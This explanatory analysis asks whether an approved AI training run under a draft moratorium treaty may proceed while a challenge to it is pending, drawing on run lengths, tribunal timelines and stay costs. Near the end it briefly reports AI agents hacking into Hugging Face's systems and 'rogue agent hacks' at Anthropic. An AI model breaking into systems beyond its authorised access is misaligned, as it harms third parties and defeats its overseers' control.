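# Whether an approved AI training run may proceed while a challenge to it is pending

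## What the question is and where it would arise

A moratorium on frontier AI training is a legal ban on training runs above a certain size. In a training run, computers repeatedly adjust the numbers inside an AI model (its weights) until the model does its task well. The largest runs, called frontier runs, use clusters of thousands of specialised chips. No such ban is in force, but several drafts exist, and the most detailed allows exemptions for individual runs. Other states would probably object to some exemptions. The developer would then need to know whether it may train while the objection is pending or must wait for the ruling.

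Suppose that an international agency votes on a Monday to exempt a training run of 4 × 10²⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP, the arithmetic steps by which the drafts measure a run) from a ban that begins at 10²⁴. The developer wants to build a medical model, and its government requested the exemption on its behalf. The applicant is whoever makes such a request, either a state itself or a developer acting through its state. On Tuesday a rival state files a challenge, a formal request that the agency reverse its decision. It argues that a model of this size may turn out to have dangerous general abilities, whatever its makers intend. The chips are ready, and the engineers could start that evening. If they have to wait and the challenge fails, the rival will have delayed the run just by filing. If they start and the challenge succeeds, the model may already exist when the ruling comes.

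Lawyers say a challenge has suspensive effect if nobody may act on the decision while the challenge is pending. In the example, the chips would stay idle from Tuesday on, before anyone had considered whether the objection had merit. If the challenge is non-suspensive, the exemption stays usable and the run may begin on Tuesday evening unless someone with the authority orders a stop. Such an order, made in a particular case, is called a stay.

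A standstill is a fixed period after a decision during which nobody may act on it, whether or not anyone has challenged it, so that objectors have time to come forward. With a standstill of ten days, the developer could not use Monday's exemption until Thursday of the following week, even if every state approved of it. Provisional measures are binding orders by an international court that protect the parties' rights until it gives judgment. They resemble a stay, but international courts usually address states, so the order would go to the developer's government, which would have to stop the developer.

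### Challenging a grant and challenging a refusal

The rival in the example challenges a grant, but an applicant may also want to challenge a refusal. A single rule for both would cause problems because suspension affects them very differently. Suspending a decision temporarily restores the position before the agency made it. The ban applied to the run before the grant, so suspending the grant stops the run. The ban also applied before the refusal, so suspending the refusal still leaves the applicant without permission.

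A refused applicant needs an interim order allowing it to train until the ruling. This is a much larger request than a stay, because the reviewing body would have to provisionally allow what a specialist agency has just refused. If the run finished before the ruling, the applicant would have obtained everything it wanted without winning the case. A drafter could reasonably exclude such orders, or make them very rare, and offer refused applicants a fast ruling instead.

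The position changes again when the agency withdraws permission it has already given. If the agency orders a pause halfway through a run and the applicant challenges the order, suspending it lets the run resume. A treaty that suspended every challenged decision would therefore let a developer lift an emergency stop by contesting it. The rule has to name the decisions that a challenge suspends, rather than cover "all decisions under this treaty".

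### The draft treaty of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute

The most detailed text for testing the example is *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which accompanies the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that regards artificial superintelligence as a threat to human survival. MIRI offers the draft as an illustration, says it is not an expert in international law, and leaves many details to annexes it has not fleshed out, so it would be a mistake to read a hidden policy into the draft's gaps.

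The draft would create an International Superintelligence Agency (ISIA), with a technical secretariat headed by a Director-General. An Executive Council of 15 states would sit above the secretariat. Its members would be the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected states. Each state would have one vote. Most decisions would need a simple majority, and no state would have a veto.

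Article IV sorts training runs by size. Below 10²² FLOP, anyone may train without oversight. Above 10²⁴ FLOP the ban applies, and for post-training (the further training of an existing model) it applies from 10²³. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) put the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 at about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B at about 5 × 10²⁴ in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, MIRI's November 2025 version of the same draft. Under the draft, a new run on the scale of either would need an exemption.

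A state must report a training run of between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP to the ISIA before it starts. The state hands over the training code and an estimate of the total FLOP, and gives agency staff supervised access to the data. If the ISIA does not respond within 30 days, the run counts as approved. The agency can prevent this by giving notice that it needs more time, and it may do so without limit. A state that finds the delay excessive can appeal to the Director or the Executive Council.

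That is the only appeal in the article. It gives no appeal to a state whose run the ISIA refuses, or to a state that objects to the approval of someone else's run. The objecting state might not learn of the approval in time. Under the text in If Anyone Builds It, the ISIA keeps information about declared runs to itself unless it finds that a run violates the treaty, so the objecting state would have to rely on its own intelligence services or a leak.

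Approval by silence also complicates the reasoning about refusals given above. In this middle band, the rule underlying a refusal only requires the applicant to report and wait. If a challenge suspended the refusal, the applicant could argue that the agency had given no effective response, that the 30 days had run out, and that the run was therefore approved. It could make the same argument if an appeal suspended a notice of extension. The more sensible reading is that a suspended response still counts as a response, but any law that combines approval by silence with suspensive effect should say so explicitly.

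Exemptions from the cap are called "carveouts" in the draft. The Executive Council can authorise them, by a two-thirds majority, for activities such as safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles and medical technology, if the Director-General judges that the activities will be carried out safely. A carveout may permit runs above 10²⁴ FLOP under ISIA oversight, or it may give runs in the middle band a presumption of approval. Since a carveout can cover a whole activity, a rival could argue either that the Council should never have granted it or that a particular "medical" run does not fall under it.

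The agency can pause a run that is under way. It may monitor the training and ask for checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. If the monitoring "indicates worrisome AI capabilities or behaviors", the ISIA can order a pause until it considers the run safe. A pending challenge is not a ground for a pause, and the power would not help the rival on Tuesday evening, when there is no training to monitor yet. The power appears in the paragraph on runs below the cap, so one has to assume that the "ISIA oversight" of a carved-out run includes it.

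That leaves Article XI, on disputes. Any state may raise a concern about the implementation of the treaty or about another state's compliance. It notifies the other state, the Director-General and the Council. The other state has 36 hours to acknowledge the notice and 5 days to clarify. If this does not resolve the matter, the complaining state may ask the Council to help adjudicate. The Council can have the secretariat collect documents, hold closed technical sessions and recommend measures. The Council has no deadline.

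In the example, the exchange between the two governments would end by about the following Monday, and the challenge would then stay with the Council for as long as the Council liked. Article XI has no rule on whether the run may continue in the meantime, and it does not give the Council the power to order a temporary stop. The Council can impose restrictions, demand the surrender of hardware or call for sanctions, but only after determining that a violation took place. A state that trains under a valid carve-out has arguably violated nothing, so the article is poorly suited to a challenge to the carve-out itself.

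The complaint would also go to the body whose vote is in dispute. If the two-thirds majority means ten of the fifteen members, and the other five voted against, the rival needs eight votes to win, so it must persuade three states to change their minds within days or weeks. The voting rules do not exclude the applicant's own state from either vote. A review could still be useful where new facts have come to light, but it looks like a weak check on an exemption that the Council granted for political reasons.

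The most natural reading of the draft is that the run continues, because nothing in it withdraws the carve-out while a complaint is pending. The rival could argue that caution should prevail until the Council has ruled, since the parties undertake in Article I not to permit activities that "materially advance" toward superintelligence. Neither side could be confident of its position, and the uncertainty is dangerous under this treaty. Article II presumes that AI development which exceeds the limits without explicit ISIA authorisation aims at superintelligence. Article XII allows states, as a last resort, to take "Protective Actions" against such development, including cyber sabotage, seizure of chips and military strikes. If a pending challenge suspends the carve-out, a developer that keeps training has lost its authorisation and the presumption applies, which gives other states a ground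 for using force that they would otherwise lack.

MIRI's draft does have a rule on interim effect for a related matter. When inaction poses a security risk, the Director-General may change the FLOP thresholds at once, and the change lapses after thirty days unless the Council approves it. A similar rule would suit challenged exemptions rather well, with an immediate stop that expires unless confirmed, but the draft does not include one.

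### The November 2025 version

The later text by Scher and colleagues changes who decides. The Executive Council starts with two members, the United States and China, and others can join. Its proactive decisions require consensus, and any member can veto decisions of the Coalition Technical Body, which replaces the ISIA secretariat. In the middle band, written approval by American and Chinese inspectors replaces approval by silence, although the commentary still describes this band as one of "reporting but not approval". The technical body now grants carve-outs, which any Council member can veto.

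Under this version, a dispute between the two leading AI powers would come earlier. If the rival in the example is China and the applicant is American, or the reverse, the rival need not file a challenge on Tuesday, because it could have blocked the exemption on Monday. It would also have known about the run, because the technical body passes everything it receives to both governments. The problem remains for a state outside the Council, and for a Council member that did not block an exemption and later changed its mind.

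Both would have to use Article XI, which would still have its 36-hour and 5-day periods but no deadline for the Council and no rule on whether the run may continue. Consensus is harder for the challenger than a majority vote was. A finding that the United States had violated the agreement would presumably need American consent, so a deadlock would let the run continue. The Council member with second thoughts might try a late veto instead, since the clause that grants the veto sets no time limit for using it. A veto after the run had started would act as a stay that one government could order alone and without giving reasons. If that is the intention, the text ought to make it explicit, because developers would be committing chips and staff in reliance on an exemption that could end at any time.

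In MIRI's commentary on Article XI, Scher and colleagues hope that a timetable of hours and days is fast enough for parties to wait for rulings before they take Protective Actions. This would require a state that might otherwise attack a data centre to wait, but they do not discuss whether the developer should wait as well. When explaining why the thresholds count FLOP, they also concede that nobody can confidently predict what a new AI will be able to do before it is trained. The rival's objection in the example is therefore hard to prove or refute on Tuesday, and a ruling before the run starts would rest largely on forecasts.

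### Other proposals

An older draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023), has no exemptions. Its moratorium threshold is also 10²⁴ FLOP, and it adds a lower "Danger Threshold" of 10²¹, above which developers must show that they follow safety regulations. A future agency could adjust the thresholds, or lift the moratorium given compelling evidence that human-level AI and superintelligence could be built safely, but it could not exempt individual runs. States would settle disputes by negotiation or other peaceful means of their choice, as under Article 33 of the UN Charter, and the draft has no provision for what happens while a dispute is pending. A dispute over one developer's permission could still arise below the cap, where each state regulates its own companies, but another state would have no forum in which to contest it.

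In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke surveys existing agreements and asks under which conditions states should relax the limits. He recommends a moratorium for a fixed period, after which an organisation founded at the start of that period specifies when development can safely resume. Because that decision would cover the whole ban, it would raise the same question on a larger scale. A state could contest it, and every developer would then want to know whether to start while the challenge was pending.

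In the United States, the closest thing to a moratorium bill is Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. According to its summary, the bill would ban superintelligence permanently and pause advanced AI development until a new federal regulator is running and has clear rules and a process for reviewing models. The summary does not mention challenges to the regulator's approvals. Under the bill, individuals who violate the pause could face up to 20 years in prison and companies a "corporate death penalty", so an engineer training a model would want to know whether its approval remained valid while being challenged.

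### The position in December 2026

The bill has not passed, and the Associated Press reported that it was unlikely to when its sponsors introduced it (*Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, Los Angeles Times, 2026). Since then, the heads of the leading laboratories have asked for legal limits. On 30 November Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for the US government to have the power to temporarily halt the development of advanced AI systems, and for a waiting period before developers may use their newest models to train successors. The same day, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI argued for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* reported both statements and judged that the Democratic victories in the midterm elections had made safety legislation more likely.

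None of this is a call for a moratorium. Amodei still considers stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" (quoted in Common Dreams, *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*, 2026). VandeHei and Allen noted that the eleven weeks since Amodei's first essay on the subject had brought "no new laws, no real enforcement" (*Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, 2026, reprinted in Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg*, 2026).

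The question could nevertheless reach a court without any moratorium. If a government may block a training run, as Amodei proposes, a developer may contest the block, and somebody has to decide whether the run can go ahead until the judgment. Suspensive effect would help the developer if the government ordered a halt to a run in progress, because the government could not enforce the order while the challenge was pending. So far no ban is in force, so there is no exemption to challenge and no ruling on one. The available evidence is by analogy, from fields that have long had to decide whether a contested activity may start, such as permits for industrial plants and disputes between states before international courts.

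## How long a training run takes and how long a challenge takes

The rule on waiting matters most when the run would be over before the ruling. Engineers can estimate the length of a run in advance, because it depends on four quantities:

time = FLOP ÷ (number of chips × FLOP per second per chip × utilisation)

Utilisation is the share of a chip's top speed that goes into training the model. Chips lose the rest while they wait for data, for one another or for a restart. The usual unit of chip speed is the H100-equivalent, the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100, which the MIRI draft in If Anyone Builds It sets at 990 trillion FLOP per second. At 40% utilisation, one H100-equivalent therefore delivers 396 trillion FLOP per second.

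Run A, a hypothetical training run, uses 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP on 10,000 H100-equivalents. Together the chips deliver 3.96 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second, so the run takes about 505,000 seconds, or just under 6 days. Run B, also hypothetical, uses 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP on 100,000 H100-equivalents and takes about 12.6 million seconds, or 146 days. Run A uses 2 times the draft's cap of 10²⁴ FLOP and Run B uses 500 times the cap, so both would need an exemption. The medical model in the earlier example, at 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, would take about 12 days on Run A's chips.

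### How far to trust the two figures

The 40% utilisation figure is the least certain input. Epoch AI, a research organisation that keeps a database of AI models, had utilisation estimates for only 22 models. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026), small runs on 80 and 160 chips reached 39 to 42%. Recent runs on newer chips had much lower utilisation. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), training settled at 21% and averaged 18% including the warm-up after restarts. Lockwood's analysis of the training of Microsoft's MAI-1 model on 8,192 chips is consistent with 20%. He also infers that the chips spent 459 of 510 hours on the training itself, so the calendar time was about a tenth longer than the computing time.

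At 20% utilisation, Run A would take 12 days and Run B 292. But the newer chips are also faster. The Beam engineers measured utilisation against a top speed of 2,250 trillion FLOP per second for Nvidia's B300, which makes one B300 about 2.3 H100-equivalents. At 21% utilisation, a B300 still delivers about 470 trillion FLOP per second, more than an H100 does at 40%, and 10,000 B300s would finish Run A in about 5 days. Anyone assessing a request for an exemption that mentions "10,000 chips" therefore needs to know which type of chip it means.

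The number of chips, which the applicant chooses, affects the length of a run more than utilisation does. At the same utilisation, Run A would take 58 days on 1,000 H100-equivalents and 14 hours on 100,000. According to Hardwareluxx's *MLPerf Training v6.1*, a report on an industry speed test, Nvidia entered a system of 10,240 chips, and SpaceX's Colossus 2 data centre now has 550,000. If one run could use all the chips in Colossus 2, Run B would take 27 days there at 40% utilisation and 53 days at 20%, even if each chip counted as only one H100-equivalent.

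An exemption that limits only the FLOP would therefore let the developer shorten the run, leaving less time for anyone to object. A drafter who wants to prevent this can specify the number and type of chips in the exemption. The MIRI draft has a similar provision in its verification rules, which let the ISIA restrict how fast chips operate so that inspectors can tell permitted work from prohibited training.

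### Published run lengths

Epoch AI has published the training times of notable models up to July 2025. The table lists some of them alongside the two invented runs.

| Training run | FLOP | Days |
|---|---|---|
| Movie Gen Video (Meta) | 1.6 × 10²⁴ | 14 |
| Run A | 2 × 10²⁴ | 6 |
| PaLM (Google) | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 64 |
| EXAONE 4.0 (LG) | 2.7 × 10²⁴ | 133 |
| Falcon-180B (Technology Innovation Institute) | 3.8 × 10²⁴ | 180 |
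| MegaScale (ByteDance) | 3.9 × 10²⁴ | 21 |
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 95 |
| Llama 3.1-405B (Meta) | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 89 |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra (Google DeepMind) | 5 × 10²⁵ | 100 |
| Grok 3 (xAI) | 3.5 × 10²⁶ | 90 |
| Run B | 5 × 10²⁶ | 146 |

Run A is faster than any published run near its size, so it represents an applicant that has a large cluster or is in a hurry. It would take 11 days at the pace of MegaScale, the fastest of those published runs, and about 99 days at the pace of EXAONE 4.0. A small developer with a few hundred chips could spend months training a model of Run A's size, and a review would have a fair chance of finishing before the training did. Run B would take 129 days at Grok 3's pace, so its 146 days look realistic for a run of that size on early-2025 hardware.

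There is less evidence for newer models. According to PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used* (2026), Greg Brockman of OpenAI described GPT-6 Astra, released in September, as the company's first run on more than 100,000 chips. OpenAI has not published the run's length. An outside tracker, *GPT 6*, puts the main phase at roughly January to July 2026 but gives no source. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, a researcher at Epoch AI estimates that a run of 10²⁷ FLOP would need at least 200,000 chips. With 200,000 chips, that run would have twice Run B's FLOP and twice its chips, so the formula again gives 146 days.

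According to Epoch AI, the length of frontier training runs has grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020. Epoch AI puts the longest sensible run at about nine months, with a range of 6 to 14, and expects frontier developers to reach that limit around 2027. Chips and training methods improve so quickly that a developer planning a longer run would do better to wait and use the improved versions. Run B at 20% utilisation would already slightly exceed nine months, and its developer would probably add chips to shorten it. Whoever designs the review can therefore assume that few runs will last much longer than nine months.

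### When a run ends

The formula covers one continuous stretch of training, but developers train a model in several stages. Pre-training, the long first stage, teaches the model general patterns from a very large body of text and other data. Post-training then refines the model, for example by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and developers reward good answers. The MIRI draft treats the two stages as separate runs and sets a lower cap for post-training, which Run A's chips would reach in 7 hours.

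The later stages of training can take a long time even when they use little computation. In *EngGPT2* (2026), a small model trained with 5.7 × 10²² FLOP, pre-training took 23 days, a middle stage took 7, and further work took about 10. Pre-training used about 97% of the FLOP but, if the stages ran one after another, only a little more than half of the 40 days. A challenge brought on day 25 would then have come after nearly all the computation was done but before the model was complete.

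At the largest developers, it is hard to name the day when a model's training ends. AI Futures Project's *Making sense of OpenAI's models* describes OpenAI's products as a base model plus some number of later trainings, although the details are the project's best guess. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company had held back large reinforcement learning runs for future versions of Astra and restarted the largest on 28 August, six days before it began to release the current version. The later stages also account for much of what a model can do. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger thezvi used OpenAI's figures to compare how well its base models predict unseen text, and found little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. He concluded that OpenAI's progress in that period came almost entirely from post-training, though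 pre-training has improved again since.

If each stage counts as a separate run, a state that was too late to stop a model's pre-training can still contest its post-training. A treaty that exempts "the model" as a whole would remove that chance and leave unclear when the exemption ends. The comparison with court proceedings below treats Runs A and B as ending with pre-training.

Developers also do a great deal of work before the main run that a challenge to the run would not affect. Epoch AI estimates that final training runs accounted for about a tenth of the roughly $5 billion that OpenAI spent on computing for research and development in 2024. Much of the rest went to experiments. During a stay, a developer could continue any experiments below the thresholds and start the main run better prepared.

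### How long international proceedings take

The most likely models for a tribunal that would hear such a challenge are the International Court of Justice (ICJ), which decides disputes between states, and the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea (ITLOS), which decides disputes under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea. Both can order provisional measures while a case is pending. The judgment on the merits, the substance of the dispute, follows written arguments and hearings and commonly takes years.

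Most of the first 24 cases at the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea (ITLOS) were urgent requests. Its *Digest of Jurisprudence* (2016) labels eight of them as provisional measures and nine as prompt release. In a prompt release case, a state asks the tribunal to order the release of a ship and crew that another state has detained. The first such case took only 21 days from application to judgment. Guinean customs boats arrested the oil tanker *Saiga* on 28 October 1997, and its flag state, Saint Vincent and the Grenadines, applied to the tribunal on 13 November. On the same day the tribunal's president set the hearing for 21 November, but Guinea's written response came on 26 November and the hearing took place on 27 and 28 November. The tribunal gave judgment on 4 December.

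The table shows how much of each run would be complete at these points if the run began on the day of the complaint. It includes the stages of a complaint under Article XI of the MIRI draft.

| Stage | Days after the complaint | Run A | Run B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft: the other state acknowledges the complaint | 1.5 | 26% | 1% |
| MIRI draft: the other state gives its clarification | 5 | 86% | 3% |
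| *Saiga*: the date first set for the hearing | 8 | finished | 5% |
| *Saiga*: Guinea's written response | 13 | finished | 9% |
| *Saiga*: end of the hearing | 15 | finished | 10% |
| *Saiga*: judgment | 21 | finished | 14% |
| MIRI draft: the Executive Council decides | no limit | finished | uncertain |
| ICJ or ITLOS: judgment on the merits | commonly years | finished | finished |

One case from 1997 is a weak basis for a forecast, and the last row reflects general experience rather than the dates of a particular case. The *Saiga* proceedings were also simpler than a dispute over a training run would be. The tribunal had to decide whether to release a ship and its crew, whereas a tribunal asked to stop a run would have to judge what an unfinished model might become able to do. A tribunal might move faster, though, if it believed the danger was immediate.

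The table also leaves out the time before the complaint. Saint Vincent applied 16 days after the arrest. The Convention gives the two states 10 days from the detention to agree on another court before one of them may apply to ITLOS. A similar negotiation period in an AI treaty would alone last longer than Run A.

### When the ruling comes after the run

If the challenge did not suspend the run, Run A would end two days before the *Saiga* hearing was due to open. Even at 20% utilisation, it would finish more than a week before the judgment, so the challenger could win the case without having stopped any of the training.

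Run B leaves time for an interim order. An order on day 21 would stop the run when it was 14% complete, with 125 days to go. But the run would pass the cap of 10²⁴ FLOP within its first 7 hours and the FLOP of GPT-4 on the seventh day. By day 21 it would have used about 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, more than the entire training of Gemini 1.0 Ultra. A checkpoint saved then would probably be weaker than a finished model trained with the same FLOP, because developers plan training around its full length. Still, the order would come long after the run had passed the size that the moratorium is meant to prevent.

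A judgment on the merits at the usual pace would also come too late for Run B. If the court refuses an interim order, the run will finish before the judgment, and if it grants one, the run will be paused for as long as the case lasts. The interim decision would therefore settle most of what the parties care about before the court had heard the full arguments. A treaty could avoid this for long runs by setting a deadline for the final ruling. Run B takes 146 days, seven times as long as the tribunal needed in the *Saiga* case, so a deadline of two or three months is conceivable. The deadline would have to depend on the length of the run, since the same run could finish in under a month on a cluster like Colossus 2.

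A case is moot when a ruling can no longer make a practical difference, usually because the disputed act is complete or the dispute has disappeared. Courts often end moot cases without deciding who was right. In 1979 the US government sued to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from revealing the "secret" of the hydrogen bomb, and later dropped the case as moot. MIRI points out in a note to its draft that the Supreme Court therefore lost a possible chance to decide whether the "born secret" doctrine, which treats some nuclear information as secret from its creation, violates the right to free speech.

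Something similar could happen with Run A. Once training ends, a request to stop it is moot. The challenger could still ask the court to declare the exemption unlawful, and what a court could do about the finished model is a separate problem. But if the court dismisses the case, it won't decide whether the medical carve-out covers such a run. The next applicant could then rely on the same reading, finish in 6 days and have its case dismissed too. A developer could even make a challenge moot on purpose by using more chips to shorten the run. A drafter can reduce this risk by providing that a challenge continues after the run ends.

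Such a clause would produce a ruling for future cases but would not stop Run A. The objecting state has to learn of the run and prepare its complaint, the reviewing body has to hear both sides, and the applicant's government has to pass any order on to the developer. All of this is unlikely to happen within the run's 6 days, and impossible within the 14 hours it would take on a larger cluster. The challenge to a run like this has to come before the run starts, which requires advance notice to other states and a standstill or a stay that lasts until somebody has considered the objection. A ten-day standstill would leave time to file and perhaps to obtain a provisional order. If a ruling took as long as the *Saiga* judgment, the developer would wait 21 days to begin a 6-day run.

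## What waiting costs the applicant

If the developer of Run A waits 21 days for a ruling and then wins, it has still paid for the delay. During those weeks it goes on paying for the chips, electricity, buildings and staff that it lined up for the run, and its competitors may gain on it. The chips are the easiest part to price, because developers can rent them by the hour:

cost of a stay = chips × hourly price × 24 × days × idle share

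The idle share is the fraction of the chips' value that the developer cannot recover through other work. It is 1 if the chips sit unused, and 0.25 if the developer finds work for them that is three quarters as valuable as the run.

The figures below assume a price of $2.50 an hour for one H100-equivalent. This is a round number for illustration, and a reviewing body should replace it with the price in the applicant's contracts. At $2.50, Run A's 10,000 chips cost $600,000 a day and Run B's 100,000 chips cost $6 million a day. Each $1 change in the hourly price changes the daily cost by $240,000 for Run A and $2.4 million for Run B.

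| Length of the stay | Run A, idle share 1 | Run A, idle share 0.25 | Run B, idle share 1 | Run B, idle share 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 days | $6 million | $1.5 million | $60 million | $15 million |
| 21 days | $12.6 million | $3.2 million | $126 million | $31.5 million |
| 28 days | $16.8 million | $4.2 million | $168 million | $42 million |
| 1 year | $219 million | $55 million | $2.2 billion | $548 million |

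At the same price, the computing for Run A costs about $3.5 million and the computing for Run B about $877 million. If the chips stand unused, a 28-day stay of Run B costs about a fifth as much as the run, while a 28-day stay of Run A costs nearly five times as much as the run. These proportions hold at any rental price, because they depend only on how long the stay lasts compared with the run. At 20% utilisation, Run B would take twice as long and cost twice as much, so the same stay would cost about a tenth as much as the run.

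The proportion for Run A is a worst case. A developer that rents a cluster for a 6-day run has little reason to hold it for another four weeks. It can let the booking lapse and book again after the ruling, losing at most the $3.5 million it paid for the unused slot. It would lose five times the cost of the run only if it could neither release the chips nor find other work for them. Run B's developer can't avoid its loss this way, because it needs the chips for five months and the stay takes up four weeks of that time.

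The cost of a stay also depends on the size of the cluster. On 1,000 chips, a 28-day stay of Run A costs $1.7 million, about half the price of the run. If the stay leaves a cluster of 100,000 chips idle, it costs $168 million, or 48 times the price of the run. If an applicant claims a loss of that size, the reviewing body should ask why a $3.5 million run needs so many chips, and whether the developer set them all aside for the whole period.

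The chip count and the price must also refer to the same chip. Pricing a cluster of the faster B300s at the H100 rate would probably understate the cost by more than half.

### Fixed commitments and staff

The rental price already includes the owner's electricity, building and profit, and the value that chips lose as better ones come out, so adding these to the rent counts them twice. A developer that owns its chips can instead divide what it paid by the hours it expects to use them, then add power and building costs. A hypothetical chip bought for $30,000 and used for five years would cost about 68 cents an hour before those additions. Idle chips draw less electricity than busy ones, so a stay may save the owner some money on power.

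Whether the developer can avoid the rest of the cost depends on its contracts. According to a confidential prospectus described in CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals*, Anthropic planned to spend at least $518 billion on computing over a decade, about 80% of it under contracts that it could not cancel or that required payment whether or not it used the capacity. Anthropic could largely cancel its agreements with xAI, worth up to $84.5 billion, but only on 90 days' notice, so a 28-day stay would end before the cancellation took effect.

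A lost month costs a developer more under some non-cancellable commitments than others. Anthropic promised to spend at least $111.1 billion with Google by July 2033 and must pay the difference if it spends less. A developer with such a commitment might make up for an idle month by spending more later, depending on the period over which the parties measure the shortfall. About $161 billion of Anthropic's commitments were leases of equipment connected with the chip company Broadcom. On a lease, the developer pays for the idle month and cannot make it up later.

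The public version of the filing, from 26 October, is less helpful on this point. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026) reported that Anthropic blacked out the total of its commitments, which run to 2045. Outside estimates of about $800 billion combine firm commitments with spending that may never happen, so they are a poor basis for calculating the cost of a stay.

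The filing's figures for past spending are more useful. Anthropic spent $8.945 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, or about $49 million a day. At the assumed price, Run B's cluster would account for about an eighth of that daily spending. The company took in about $90 million a day over the same months, so 28 idle days for Run B would cost it less than two days' revenue. A company of that size could bear the cost of the idle chips, but even the $16.8 million in Run A's worst case could end a project run by a hospital consortium or a small developer.

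Developers also commit to computing capacity early. Anthropic buys it 12 to 18 months ahead, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026), probably long before a developer would know whether anyone will contest a particular run. If the treaty itself contains a ten-day standstill, the developer can arrange for the chips to arrive ten days later and lose very little. It cannot plan for a stay this way, so a ten-day stay would cost it more than a ten-day standstill.

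Staff usually cost less than chips. In another invented example, a team of 100 people who each cost $500,000 a year would cost $3.8 million over 28 days, compared with $168 million for Run B's chips. The two figures are closer for Run A, but engineers can do other work during a stay more easily than chips can. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security work from April 2026. Dozens of people who had worked on making its models more capable have since moved to safety and security teams.

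### Whether the chips would stand idle

An idle share of 1 is unrealistic for a large commercial laboratory. According to Tom's Hardware, Anthropic runs its computing capacity as "a single, shared resource across all workloads", and customers want more of it than the company can supply. OpenAI has had the same shortage. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that OpenAI stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan in September 2026 because its newest model used so much capacity. Either company could probably have put thousands of spare chips to use within days.

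The substitute work might pay well. In the first half of 2026 Anthropic earned $16.29 billion in revenue and spent $2.38 billion on serving customers, which left it 85 cents of every dollar. If it could sell the freed capacity on similar terms, it would earn far more than the chips cost to rent. Yet Anthropic devoted at least 66% of its computing to training, research and internal use when it could have sold more of it to customers, presumably because it expected the research to be worth more in the long run. The loss from a stay is the difference between the value of the run and the value of the substitute work. That loss may be well below the rental price, but it would not be zero for a developer that preferred the run to the sales.

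There are also practical obstacles to using idle training chips to serve customers. Anthropic now trains sensitive models on isolated clusters to make their weights harder to steal, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Engineers can't easily switch an isolated cluster to answering customers' questions. Anthropic also uses four families of chips from different suppliers, and software written for one may need work before it runs on another.

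The chips are most likely to stand idle when the moratorium forbids the other uses. The MIRI draft lets a developer run experiments below 10²² FLOP without oversight, but at 40% utilisation, Run A's chips would finish an experiment of that size in 42 minutes and Run B's in about 4. To fill the four weeks, the developer would need almost 1,000 separate experiments of that size on Run A's cluster, and more than 9,000 on Run B's. Inspectors would be right to suspect that some of them were parts of a single larger run.

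Larger experiments would fill the time much more easily, since ten runs of 10²⁴ FLOP would keep Run A's cluster busy for four weeks. But under the draft, approval for runs of that size can take 30 days or more, which is longer than the stay. An applicant that expects a challenge can therefore reduce its losses by getting a stock of smaller runs approved beforehand. If it has neither approved runs nor customers to serve, as might be true of a university with a single medical project, the idle share is close to 1 unless it can let somebody else use the chips.

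### Stopping a run that has already started

Developers regularly save checkpoints during training, so a run interrupted by a stay can resume from the latest one. They lose the work done since that checkpoint, unless they have a few hours' notice and can save a new one before they stop. If Run B's engineers save a checkpoint every hour, a stay without notice would lose them at most an hour of training, worth $250,000 at the assumed price.

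Restarting also takes time, because the engineers have to check the machines, reload the model and bring the cluster back up to speed. In the Beam run, warm-up after restarts reduced useful output by about a seventh, and about a tenth of the hours in Microsoft's MAI-1 run went to something other than training. These figures are only a rough guide to the effect of an ordered stop, because developers expect and prepare for ordinary interruptions. If restarting Run B took a whole day, it would add $6 million to the cost of a 28-day stay, which is already up to $168 million.

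A stop halfway is therefore hardly more expensive than a stay of the same length before the start. Repeated stops cost more because the developer has to restart each time, so a reviewing body has reason not to lift a stay until it is fairly sure it won't reimpose it. After a pause of many months, the developer might also decide that the half-trained model is out of date and begin again with better chips and methods. It would then lose everything it had spent on the run, which would be $126 million if the stop came on day 21 of Run B.

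### What Anthropic and OpenAI gave up in 2026

Several pauses in 2026 offer evidence of what a delay costs. In the summer, after its agents had broken into the AI company Hugging Face's systems, OpenAI stopped part of its training for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. It continued smaller training jobs and evaluations to test its safeguards, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. Even so, OpenAI wrote that the new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". Nolan reported that Anthropic paused the training of unreleased models for several weeks after its own incidents.

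The 20% in The Next Web's title is the extra computing that OpenAI's new monitoring system needs for the high-risk work it covers. On Run B, a 20% surcharge would be about $175 million, slightly more than the worst-case cost of a 28-day stay. OpenAI accepted a cost of about that size for safety, so a reviewing body need not treat a similar cost as unbearable for a large developer.

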